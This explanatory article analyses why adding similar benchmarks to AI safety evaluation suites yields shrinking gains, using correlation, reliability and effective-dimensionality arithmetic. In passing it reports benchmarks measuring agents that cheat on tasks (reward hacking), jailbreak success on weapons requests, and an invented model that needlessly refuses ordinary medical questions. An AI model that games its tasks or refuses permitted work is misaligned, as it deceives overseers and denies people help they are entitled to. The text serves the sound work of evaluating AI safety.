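# Diminishing returns from adding automated benchmarks to AI evaluation suites

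## What is an evaluation suite, and what could make a larger one better?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Companies that build large language models run each new model on many benchmarks before release, and outside testers run more. Some benchmarks test general capability, such as mathematics or programming. Others test safety-relevant properties, which are capabilities or tendencies that affect the risk of harm, such as complying with dangerous requests, deceiving users or helping with an attack. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks whose results people read together, often as one combined score.

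Safety suites have grown. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks and tested 24 models on them. At the time, researchers had published about a hundred safety benchmarks, and evaluators of leading models were using twelve. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, announced twelve new benchmarks, developed with the chip maker NVIDIA, that expanded its public suite from five to seventeen.

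A suite of seventeen benchmarks may bring a reader closer than a suite of five to what a specialist would conclude about a model, depending on what the new tests detect that the old ones did not. The gain shrinks as similar tests accumulate.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

The simplest scoring rule is exact match, where a program checks whether the model returned the right letter for a multiple-choice question. Safety items mostly call for free text, which is harder to grade. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks that together use most of the common grading methods. For AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a program searches the answer for particular strings of text, typically stock refusal phrases. For Do-Not-Answer, a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories)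 labels the answer. HarmBench uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer.

All of these grading methods make mistakes. A phrase search will pass an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions. Graders that read the whole text can also get such answers wrong. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety questions, warns that specialised safety classifiers may misjudge answers that mix a refusal with unsafe help. Answers from small language models are often hard to grade because they are incoherent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that automated judges labelled so many of these models' answers "ambiguous" that rankings by mean score became unstable, and it recommends that human experts review the ambiguous cases.

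The scoring rule is part of the benchmark, which people forget when they compare results by benchmark name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score AdvBench with a phrase search, while *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses an LLM judge, so their figures come from two different tests. *Safety Mid-Training* also uses the same judge model for all ten of its safety benchmarks, so any quirk of that judge affects all ten scores.

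An agent is a model working inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions such as running a command or opening a web page. An agent's score on a test depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model may score differently in another scaffold.

### The table of models by benchmarks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and groups its seventeen benchmarks into nine risk areas. Two benchmarks measure how often a single attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards) gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Lower scores are better on all three. Three models released in November 2026 scored as follows:

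| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Nearly every statistical analysis of suites begins from a table like this, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Real tables have missing scores. Gray Swan, for example, has chemical misuse scores for 54 models but reward hacking scores for only 20. Developers also test one model in several configurations, with and without the filters used in the finished product, and a row may not show which configuration was chosen.

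Adding an existing benchmark to a suite takes little computing time. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in about 1,050 hours on H200 processors. That is about twenty minutes per model on each benchmark, not counting any fees for access to closed models. They limited the work by using at most 1,000 items from each benchmark and excluding benchmarks that needed human scoring.

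Human scoring is the main expense. Running the eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues on 192 models produces about a million answers, and an expert who spent one minute on each would need more than eight working years. Assessing a single model in one area of risk is slow too. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report eighteen days later, on November 13.

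Writing a good benchmark from scratch is expensive. Gray Swan has paid over a million dollars in prizes through the public competitions that supply attacks for its tests. But the developer can spread that cost over every later model.

### Correlation and R squared

To ask whether two columns of the table tell the same story, researchers usually compute a correlation. The Pearson correlation between scores $x$ and $y$ over models $m$ is

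$$r = \frac{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})(y_m-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_m (y_m-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the column averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models far above average in one column are far above average in the other. For the chemical and biological columns above, $r$ is 0.996.

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Here it is exactly 1, since all three columns put the models in the same order. If Astra and Sol traded places on biological misuse, Spearman would drop to 0.5, but Pearson would change only slightly, to 0.95. Pearson would stay high because Gemini 4 Neon would still be far from the other two and dominate the sums. None of these values means much with three models, because two unrelated benchmarks would rank three models identically one time in six.

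R squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that can be predicted from others. With a single predictor and a straight-line fit, it is the square of Pearson's $r$, so a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only 49% of the variation. If an analyst predicts expert ratings from a weighted sum of benchmarks, and fits and checks the prediction on the same models, adding another benchmark can never lower R squared. With four models and three benchmarks, the fit will normally be perfect even if the scores are random numbers. A rise in R squared is therefore evidence that a new benchmark improves the prediction only when it is measured on models that were not used for fitting.

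### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement under other conditions of the same kind. If lasting differences between models have a variance of 16 and the noise in a single run adds 9, reliability is 16/25, or 0.64, and the scores from two separate runs would have a correlation of about 0.64.

When comparing rankings, one has to say which conditions changed. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with earlier ones from HELM, a large benchmarking project at Stanford. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks. It was only 0.25 on four others, where the model writes a free answer that must match a label exactly, probably because HELM had put worked examples in the prompt and Desai and colleagues had not. The comparison covers only three models, so the figures are rough,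 but they suggest how much changing the prompt format can alter a ranking. *BetterBench*, a 2024 review of 24 benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, found that most benchmark developers did not report statistical significance.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the interpretation people put on it, for example that a higher score means a safer model. In one item from BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model may answer "John" because it has a stereotype about men or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This problem would be just as large if BBQ were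 perfectly reliable, meaning that every rerun gave identical scores.

### The item response model

A plain pass rate counts every item equally, although some items separate models far better than others. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates this from the answers. In the two-parameter version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the chance that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

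$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty (the ability at which the chance of passing is one half) and $a_j$ is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. A model half a unit above an item's difficulty passes 62% of the time if $a_j$ is 1 and 82% of the time if $a_j$ is 3. An item that every model passes gives no information about how they differ. "Ability" is a technical term, and on a benchmark that rewards refusal it means readiness to refuse.

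### What counts as expert judgement

Expert judgement is the standard for assessing automated scores. It means a rating or ranking of models or their answers by people qualified in the relevant risk, such as a clinician for advice on drug doses or a virologist for help with viruses. Experts disagree with one another, so their judgement can't be treated as the truth, and they use benchmarks themselves. SecureBio's report, for example, rests partly on benchmark results, to which its specialists added a view of which result mattered. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's test of evading screening. SecureBio identified this as its most consequential finding, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of the requests.

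Experts can judge single answers or whole models. For a single answer, they ask whether the model did the right thing given the input, which is roughly the question in Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). To judge a whole model, they have to weigh many behaviours together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of the model as an agent, it helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate of the models compared and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Nobody can tell from one answer whether that makes it more or less safe than its predecessor.

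Agreement between automated scores and expert judgement, measured as correlation, can be high across individual answers but low across models, or the reverse. Suppose model A gives 4 harmful answers in 100 and model B gives 6. An LLM judge that misses five of B's six harmful answers but makes no other errors labels 195 of the 200 answers correctly, yet ranks B as safer than A. A judge that mislabels a random fifth of all answers is far less accurate, but if the true harm rates were 5% and 15%, it would on average report 23% and 29%, and with enough answers it would rank the models correctly. Anyone claiming that automated scores "agree with experts" therefore needs to specify whether the correlation is across answers or across models.

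### What "better" can mean

People may add benchmarks to a suite to get a more precise score, meaning one that would change less if the evaluation were repeated. They may also want closer agreement with experts, or wider coverage, which is the share of the properties they care about that at least one test responds to. Greater precision tends to improve agreement a little, because noise in a score pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero. Otherwise, a suite can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight separate evaluations under biological and chemical risk. They may well measure different skills within biology, but a ninth would not help a reader worried about deception.

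A larger suite can give a more precise score that still disagrees with expert judgment, as an invented example shows. Model A refuses 96% of harmful requests and model B refuses 92%. Experts who have worked with both rank B higher, because B mostly answers the remaining harmful requests with harmless generalities, while A also refuses many ordinary medical questions. On one benchmark of 200 harmful requests, the 4-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points (treating the answers as independent), so the benchmark cannot separate the models. Adding four benchmarks of the same kind and size cuts the margin to about 2.1 points. The combined score is now precise enough to separate the models, but it places A above B, and none of the five benchmarks measures needless refusal.

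Suppose the developers then add a single benchmark of benign requests, of which A answers 60% and B answers 95%. This widens coverage, and the unweighted average of the six benchmarks is now 90 for A and 92.5 for B, which matches the experts' order. But if the developers keep adding refusal benchmarks with the same results, A overtakes B. With nine refusal benchmarks and one of benign requests, the average is 92.4 for A and 92.3 for B.

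## Why do the gains shrink as similar benchmarks are added?

Similar benchmarks tend to have the same errors, and averaging their scores reduces only the errors they don't share. How much each addition helps depends on how strongly a benchmark correlates with expert judgement and how strongly the benchmarks correlate with one another. All correlations in this section are calculated across models.

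### The agreement of an average

We put a suite of $n$ benchmarks and the expert ratings on a common scale by subtracting each one's average over the models and dividing by its standard deviation, so each has a variance of 1. We assume that each benchmark correlates $v$ with the ratings and $r$ with every other benchmark, and that the suite's score is a plain average.

On this scale correlations and covariances are the same thing, so the average has a covariance of $v$ with the expert ratings, however large $n$ is. Its variance is the sum of $n$ variances of 1 and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r$, divided by $n^2$:

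$$\frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2} = r + \frac{1-r}{n}$$

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the agreement between the average and the experts:

$$R = \frac{v}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/n}}$$

As $n$ grows, the term $(1-r)/n$ vanishes and $R$ approaches a ceiling of $v/\sqrt{r}$. With $v$ and $r$ both at 0.5, an invented but convenient case, the results are:

| Number of benchmarks | Agreement with experts (R) | R squared |
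|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The first three additions raise agreement by 0.13, and the next twelve raise it by 0.05. The second benchmark adds 0.083 to R squared, the ninth adds 0.006, and the seventeenth adds less than 0.002. The gains shrink because averaging does not reduce the covariances between benchmarks, which make up a growing share of the terms in the variance of the average. They are two of the four terms with two benchmarks and 240 of the 256 terms with sixteen.

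In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) apply the same sum to the uncertainty in a single model's average score. They note that assuming independence understates the variance if results on different tasks are positively correlated.

Psychologists worked out this arithmetic for mental tests more than a century ago. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, and Brown (1910), in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*, independently published a formula for what happens to a test's reliability when someone makes the test $n$ times as long with more items of the same kind:

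$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of the original test. If we treat each benchmark as a section of one long test, and use the correlation between sections as the reliability of each, then four benchmarks with $r = 0.5$ have a combined reliability of 0.80 and sixteen have 0.94. The agreement formula multiplies the ceiling by the square root of this reliability. So adding benchmarks of the same kind improves agreement only by making the score more reliable, and almost no gain is left once reliability is close to 1.

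The gains shrink faster when the benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another. A suite reaches 95% of its ceiling with three benchmarks if the correlation between them, $r$, is 0.8, with ten if it is 0.5, and with 38 if it is 0.2.

Spearman later covered composites of different tests in *Correlations of Sums or Differences* (1913), and the formula for $R$ is a special case of the correlation between a sum and another variable. The formula was later used in research on combining advice. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the version for the average of several experts to a 1978 paper by Robin Hogarth, who used it to ask how many experts to consult. Hogarth concluded that adding experts who lower the average correlation within the group helps more than adding those with the best individual records.

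### What averaging cannot remove

To see where the ceiling comes from, split the score on benchmark $i$ into three parts:

$$x_i = aT + bS + cE_i$$

$T$ is the property that experts judge, $S$ is an irrelevant part that all the benchmarks share, and $E_i$ is noise specific to benchmark $i$, including the quirks of its items. The three parts are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1 across models, and $a^2+b^2+c^2=1$. If the expert ratings match $T$ exactly, then $v = a$ and $r = a^2 + b^2$. In the table above, a quarter of each benchmark's variance therefore comes from the property, a quarter from the shared irrelevant part and half from noise.

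Averaging $n$ benchmarks leaves $aT$ and $bS$ unchanged and reduces the variance of the noise to $c^2/n$. With unlimited benchmarks the noise disappears, and the average is an equal mixture of $T$, which experts care about, and $S$, which they don't. Half its variance comes from $T$, so $R^2$ is 0.50 and $R$ is 0.71. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) make a similar distinction in *ROPOLL* for panels of LLM judges, where averaging reduces errors that centre on the truth but does not remove bias.

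In the earlier example of models A and B, $S$ was a readiness to refuse anything that looks sensitive, which raised A's score on every refusal benchmark. If one LLM judge grades the whole suite and gives higher scores to a particular style of refusal, then a model's use of that style is part of $S$. General reasoning ability could also be part of it. But $S$ has to differ between models. If a judge scores every model five points too low, all the scores are wrong, but their correlation with anything else doesn't change.

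Spearman reports that critics of his earlier formula for correcting correlations for measurement error had come to accept it for truly "accidental" errors, but objected that in psychology the differences between successive measurements often aren't accidental. The same objection applies to the expectation that a large benchmark suite will average its errors away.

The spread of one model's benchmark scores does not reveal a large $S$. Suppose an analyst has a model's scores on sixteen of these benchmarks and uses their spread to estimate the error in their average. Only the noise spreads the scores apart, so the estimate is 0.18 on the common scale. The real typical error is 0.53, three times as large, because every score has shifted in the same direction. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, similarly warns that when expert forecasters depend on one another, the spread of their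 predictions may considerably understate the uncertainty.

Correlation between benchmarks does not lower the ceiling on agreement when it comes only from the property itself. If $b$ is zero, the benchmarks correlate only because they all respond to $T$. Then $r = v^2$, and the ceiling $v/\sqrt{r}$ is 1. With $v$ still at 0.5, $r$ falls to 0.25, and agreement for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 benchmarks is 0.50, 0.63, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.92. The gains still shrink, but only because each added benchmark leaves less noise to remove.

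A high correlation between benchmarks can accompany either a high or a low ceiling on the suite's correlation with expert judgement. If the benchmarks correlate 0.64 with one another, the ceiling is 1 when each correlates 0.8 with expert judgement, and 0.63 when each correlates 0.5 with it. An analyst needs expert ratings of the same models to tell these two suites apart, because benchmark scores alone are not enough.

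A low correlation isn't necessarily good either, because noise lowers it. In Broomell and Budescu's model, where judges form opinions by weighing the same cues, the opinions of less reliable judges correlate less, and the same is true of benchmark scores. Adding enough noise to double the variance of each benchmark in the table lowers $v$ to 0.35 and $r$ to 0.25. The ceiling stays at 0.71, but sixteen benchmarks now reach only 0.65. A developer who picks benchmarks just because they correlate weakly with the rest may end up with noisy ones.

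Expert ratings also contain errors. If the ratings correlate 0.9 with $T$ and their errors are unrelated to the benchmarks, every agreement figure above shrinks by a tenth, and the ceiling of 0.71 becomes 0.64. If experts have looked at the benchmark results before rating the models, their ratings also contain some of $S$, and agreement with them overstates how well the suite measures the property.

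### Twelve similar benchmarks or five mixed ones

Suppose a developer has four benchmarks of the kind in the table, with an agreement of 0.63, and can add one more. Another of the same kind would raise agreement to 0.65. The developer could instead add a weaker benchmark that correlates only 0.4 with expert judgement but lacks the irrelevant part the four share. It has only the property in common with them, so it correlates $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ with each.

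With the best possible weights, the four old benchmarks and the weaker one reach an agreement of 0.68. It takes twelve benchmarks of the original kind to reach exactly the same agreement (R squared is 6/13 in both cases). Adding one weak but different benchmark therefore raises agreement as much as adding eight that are individually stronger. The best weights give the new benchmark about 1.4 times the weight of each old one, but a plain average of the five also comes to 0.68 after rounding, so the gain doesn't depend on careful weighting.

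A benchmark that responds to $S$ in the opposite direction can do better still. The set of benign requests in the earlier example was one, because a model that tends to refuse everything scores lower on it. If the new benchmark has the same 0.4 for the property but −0.3 for $S$, its correlation with each of the others falls to 0.05. The five benchmarks together then reach 0.73, which is higher than any number of benchmarks of the original kind could reach.

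*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found a similar pattern in human judgement. It compared two ways of improving people's estimates of correlations: averaging one expert's answers from different methods, and averaging different experts' answers. Both helped, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more. A likely reason is that one person's answers share that person's misunderstandings, whatever the method. The study was about people, but if AI benchmarks behave similarly, a test written by a new team and graded in a new way should usually improve an evaluation suite more than another set of questions run through the same grader.

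### What a new benchmark adds

In general, the gain from a new benchmark depends on what is left of its scores after subtracting the best prediction that a weighted sum of the existing benchmarks' scores can give. The correlation between this remainder and the expert ratings is called the semi-partial correlation, and its square is exactly how much the new benchmark adds to R squared when all the weights are optimal. Psychologists call this gain incremental validity.

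When the new benchmark correlates equally with each of the existing ones, and these are alike, the gain is

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - Rq)^2}{1-q^2}$$

where $R$ is the agreement of the existing average and $q$ is the correlation between that average and the new benchmark. The product $Rq$ is the correlation with experts that the new benchmark would have if it merely repeated what the suite already measures. It helps by departing from that figure.

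The table applies the rule to four candidates for the suite of four benchmarks, which starts from an agreement of 0.63:

| Candidate for fifth place | Correlation with experts | Correlation with each of the four | Gain in R squared | Agreement, best weights | Agreement, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another of the same kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weaker, without the shared part | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
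| Weaker, with more of the shared part | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Perfect measure of the shared part | 0 | 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

One of the two candidates with a correlation of 0.4 adds as much as eight ordinary benchmarks, while the other adds nothing and makes a plain average slightly worse. A developer who tested each candidate separately against expert ratings would find them equally good.

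The benchmark in the last row gives the largest gain even though it has no correlation with expert judgement. It measures the irrelevant part of each model's score, so an analyst can subtract that part by giving the benchmark a negative weight. Psychometricians call such a variable a suppressor. A perfect suppressor is unrealistic, and subtracting it would reduce agreement if experts considered that part relevant. Including the benchmark in a plain average would lower agreement from 0.63 to 0.52.

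These gains are for weights that are best across the whole population of models. An analyst who estimates the weights from a small table still has to check the gain on models not used in the fitting.

### The effective number of benchmarks

Another way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, answered this for a decision maker who consults several experts. If each expert's estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors are independent, the average of $k$ experts has an error variance of $\sigma^2/k$. If the errors of $n$ experts all correlate $r$, it is $\sigma^2(r + (1-r)/n)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $k$ gives the effective number:

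$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, the equivalent number of independent sources approaches $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, sixteen are equivalent to 1.9, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". They also found that the value of the information can level off well below that of perfect information.

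Broomell and Budescu note that this formula is essentially the same as the one for the agreement of an average. The effective number is $(R/v)^2$, the factor by which averaging multiplies the R squared of a single source. They also list correlations between human experts from earlier studies: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.

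That figure needs careful reading because the correlation between forecasts differs from the correlation between their errors. Good forecasters of the same quantity agree partly because they are right. Clemen and Winkler's model uses the correlation between errors, whereas the formula for $R$ uses the correlation between scores, so the two give different effective numbers for the same suite.

In the example where $v$ and $r$ are both 0.5, each benchmark's error has a shared part with variance 0.25 and its own noise with variance 0.5. The correlation between any two benchmarks' errors is therefore one third. By the error version, sixteen benchmarks are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, with a limit of three as more are added. The score version gives 1.9, with a limit of two.

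The two versions differ far more when the benchmarks' errors have no shared part. The scores then correlate at 0.25, so the score version limits the effective number of benchmarks to four. That limit corresponds to perfect agreement, because a single benchmark has an R squared of 0.25 and four times that is 1. The error version counts sixteen benchmarks as sixteen, because their errors are independent. An effective number calculated from benchmark scores alone measures how much the scores overlap, and some of that overlap may be the property that the suite is supposed to measure.

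According to INSEAD Knowledge, ten similar experts may give only as much information as two or three independent sources. Under the formula, this happens when the correlation between their errors is about 0.26 to 0.44, so even fairly modest correlation can remove most of the information that extra experts would add.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

Real benchmarks don't all correlate equally, but the formula for $R$ is still exact for a plain average if $v$ is the average over benchmarks and $r$ is the average over pairs. The formula is unreliable for predicting the effect of adding another benchmark.

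In a hypothetical suite of sixteen benchmarks, split into four families of four, each benchmark correlates 0.5 with expert judgement, 0.8 with the others in its family and 0.3 with those in other families. The plain average of all sixteen correlates 0.76 with expert judgement. Adding a fifth family of four raises this to 0.78. Adding four benchmarks to an existing family lowers it to 0.75, because that family now has twice the weight of the others. The formula with a fixed average correlation would predict a small gain in both cases.

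Such a mixture may not have an exact effective number. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as an equal or smaller number of independent ones, but that in some cases one can only put bounds on that number.

The formulas also assume linear relationships. A benchmark on which nearly every model scores close to 100% may separate weak models well but fail to separate strong ones, and a single correlation across all models doesn't show this difference. Experts may also judge a model by its worst result, in which case a good average on the other results doesn't compensate.

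R squared is a poor guide to the value of tests for rare, serious dangers because it measures average agreement across all models. Suppose one model in 200 gives real help with a biological weapon, and experts rate it three standard deviations below the average. A benchmark that flags only this model, and is uncorrelated with the rest of the suite, adds just 0.045 to R squared. It could still be the most important test in the suite for anyone deciding whether to release that model, so a small gain in R squared is not a reason to drop it.

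Every correlation also depends on which models are in the table. If they range from tiny models to the largest ones, unrelated abilities can appear to go together. Brown faced the same problem with London schoolchildren, because older children do better on most tests. He therefore kept his groups as homogeneous as possible. One consisted of 66 boys from a single school, all between 11 and 12.

Narrowing the population of models can raise or lower the ceiling. Suppose an analyst restricts the table to the newest large models. If this halves the variance in the property and leaves the other parts unchanged, the ceiling falls from 0.71 to 0.58. If it halves only the variance in the shared irrelevant part, the ceiling rises to 0.82. Developers can also shift these correlations by training their models to do well on published benchmarks, so a ceiling estimated from last year's models may be wrong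 for this year's.

Even with a stable population, $v$ is hard to estimate. If an analyst has expert ratings for 20 models and finds a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 200 models, slightly more than Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60. That is still too wide to distinguish a benchmark with a correlation of 0.5 from one with 0.4.

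## How many different things do general capability suites measure?

Most published analyses of overlap between benchmarks are about general capability, because the largest public tables of scores cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In these tables, models that do well on one subject tend to do well on the others. Researchers summarise the overlap by estimating how many separate ways models differ in their scores. Without expert ratings, this estimate shows only how much each new benchmark repeats the existing ones.

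### Principal components

Take an invented suite of three benchmarks. Two test mathematics and correlate 0.7 with each other across models. The third tests instruction following and correlates 0.3 with each of the other two. An analyst puts the scores on the same common scale as before and arranges their correlations in a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.7&0.3\\0.7&1&0.3\\0.3&0.3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second is the one that varies most among all weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as benchmarks. The weights are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the variances of the components are its eigenvalues. Here they are:

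| Component | Weights (maths A : maths B : instructions) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 : 3 : 2 | 1.9 | 63% |
| Second | 1 : 1 : −3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Third | 1 : −1 : 0 | 0.3 | 10% |

A reader can check the first row by multiplying the top row of the matrix by the weights, which gives 3 + 2.1 + 0.6 = 5.7, or 1.9 times 3. The first component is close to an overall average. The second contrasts mathematics with instruction following, and the third contrasts the two mathematics benchmarks.

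### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality condenses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ into one number:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For the three benchmarks, $d$ is 9/(3.61 + 0.64 + 0.09), or 2.07. It would be 1 if they all correlated perfectly and 3 if they were all uncorrelated.

The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of benchmarks $n$, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries. So the same number follows directly from the correlations:

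$$d = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two benchmarks. This is the formula for the effective number of benchmarks with $r$ squared, which makes the result larger. Sixteen benchmarks that all correlate 0.5 have an effective dimensionality of 3.4 but an effective number of only 1.9. Noise also raises $d$, and three columns of random numbers have an effective dimensionality close to 3.

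### Factor analysis

Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden factors cause the correlations between benchmark scores, and that each score also has a part unrelated to the other benchmarks. With one factor $f$, the score on benchmark $i$ is $x_i = l_i f + e_i$, where the loading $l_i$ is the benchmark's correlation with the factor and $e_i$ is the unrelated part. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis amounts to the same model with every $e_i$ set to zero. The quirks of one benchmark's wording or answer format therefore end up in the components.

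In the example, a single factor with loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.36 reproduces all three correlations. It leaves 87% of the variance in the instruction benchmark unexplained, which could reflect a separate skill or just noise. The table therefore has about two effective dimensions, even though one common factor explains all of its correlations.

Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They shuffle each column separately many times to remove any real correlation between columns, then keep only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled tables.

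### Six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied effective dimensionality to the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models. The leaderboard's second version scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (questions in 14 academic subjects).

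The six scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.7, and the first component accounts for 76% of the variance. The Spearman correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro is 0.96 and stays between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models. Dropping MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, compared with 0.30 for IFEval, which has the largest effect because it correlates least with the other benchmarks.

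Even at a correlation of 0.96, individual models can rank differently. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the average, 1,477 models moved more than 100 places and the leader fell to fourth. BBH and MMLU-Pro are near-duplicates for describing the whole population, but a developer comparing two particular models may still get a different result from each benchmark.

The study also covers 22 benchmarks and suites, most of them item by item. For these, the calculation uses a table of passes and fails, with items in place of benchmarks. Fifteen of the 22 have enough rows and columns that the size of the table doesn't constrain the figure. Among these fifteen, the figure ranges from 1.5 for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, to 33 for one version of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks.

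A suite's stated categories are a poor guide to these figures. The Berkeley benchmark has 20 categories, which the analysis reduces to seven groups. Scores on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an average correlation of 0.95, and mathematics and physics correlate at 0.99. BigCodeBench has only one label, practical coding, but 100 of its tasks that use the same software library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with 19 for 100 tasks drawn from seven libraries. Adding topics to a suite may therefore add very little if models answer all of them in the same way.

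### Why the figure is not a count of abilities

Sha and Zhao describe effective dimensionality as an upper bound and warn against reading it as a count of skills. A single pass or fail is a noisy measurement, so even two items that test the same skill correlate weakly, and the formula counts the noise as extra dimensions. In simulated data with a known number of abilities, the formula overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. A correction for pass/fail data roughly halves the estimate.

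The version of BigCodeBench with 153 models has an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight of its components exceeded what shuffled data produce. When the researchers repeatedly split the models into two halves, only the first component clearly recurred in both, and the second did so marginally.

Effective dimensionality can also understate the number of abilities a suite measures. Suppose three real and unrelated abilities account for 90%, 5% and 5% of the variance in a suite's scores. The effective dimensionality is then only 1.2, because the formula squares the eigenvalues, which gives the small ones very little weight. On the Berkeley benchmark, parallel analysis found three factors, but the effective dimensionality was 1.5. Sha and Zhao say their figure of 1.7 for the Open LLM Leaderboard may be an underestimate, since a table with six columns cannot show more than six dimensions.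 It is therefore reasonable to call effective dimensionality an "upper bound" for large tables of passes and fails, but not for a handful of averaged scores.

A suite's effective dimensionality depends as much on how finely its scores are broken down as on what it tests. MMLU-Pro has an effective dimensionality of 1.1 when the columns are its 14 subject scores, 6.8 when they are about 12,000 individual questions answered by 47 models, and 20.8 with a similar number of questions and 118 models. Comparing two suites by this figure makes sense only if their score tables have similar numbers of rows and columns and include similar models.

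High correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks test the same ability, because current models may be improving at two different abilities together. A model trained in an unusual way could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, and an evaluator who had dropped one as redundant would miss the difference.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

Mixing small and large models inflates the correlations between benchmarks, just as mixing ages would have done among Brown's schoolchildren. Suppose half the models are small and half are large, and the large ones score 20 points higher on average on each of two benchmarks. Within each half, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on one are uncorrelated with scores on the other. Across all the models, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.8.

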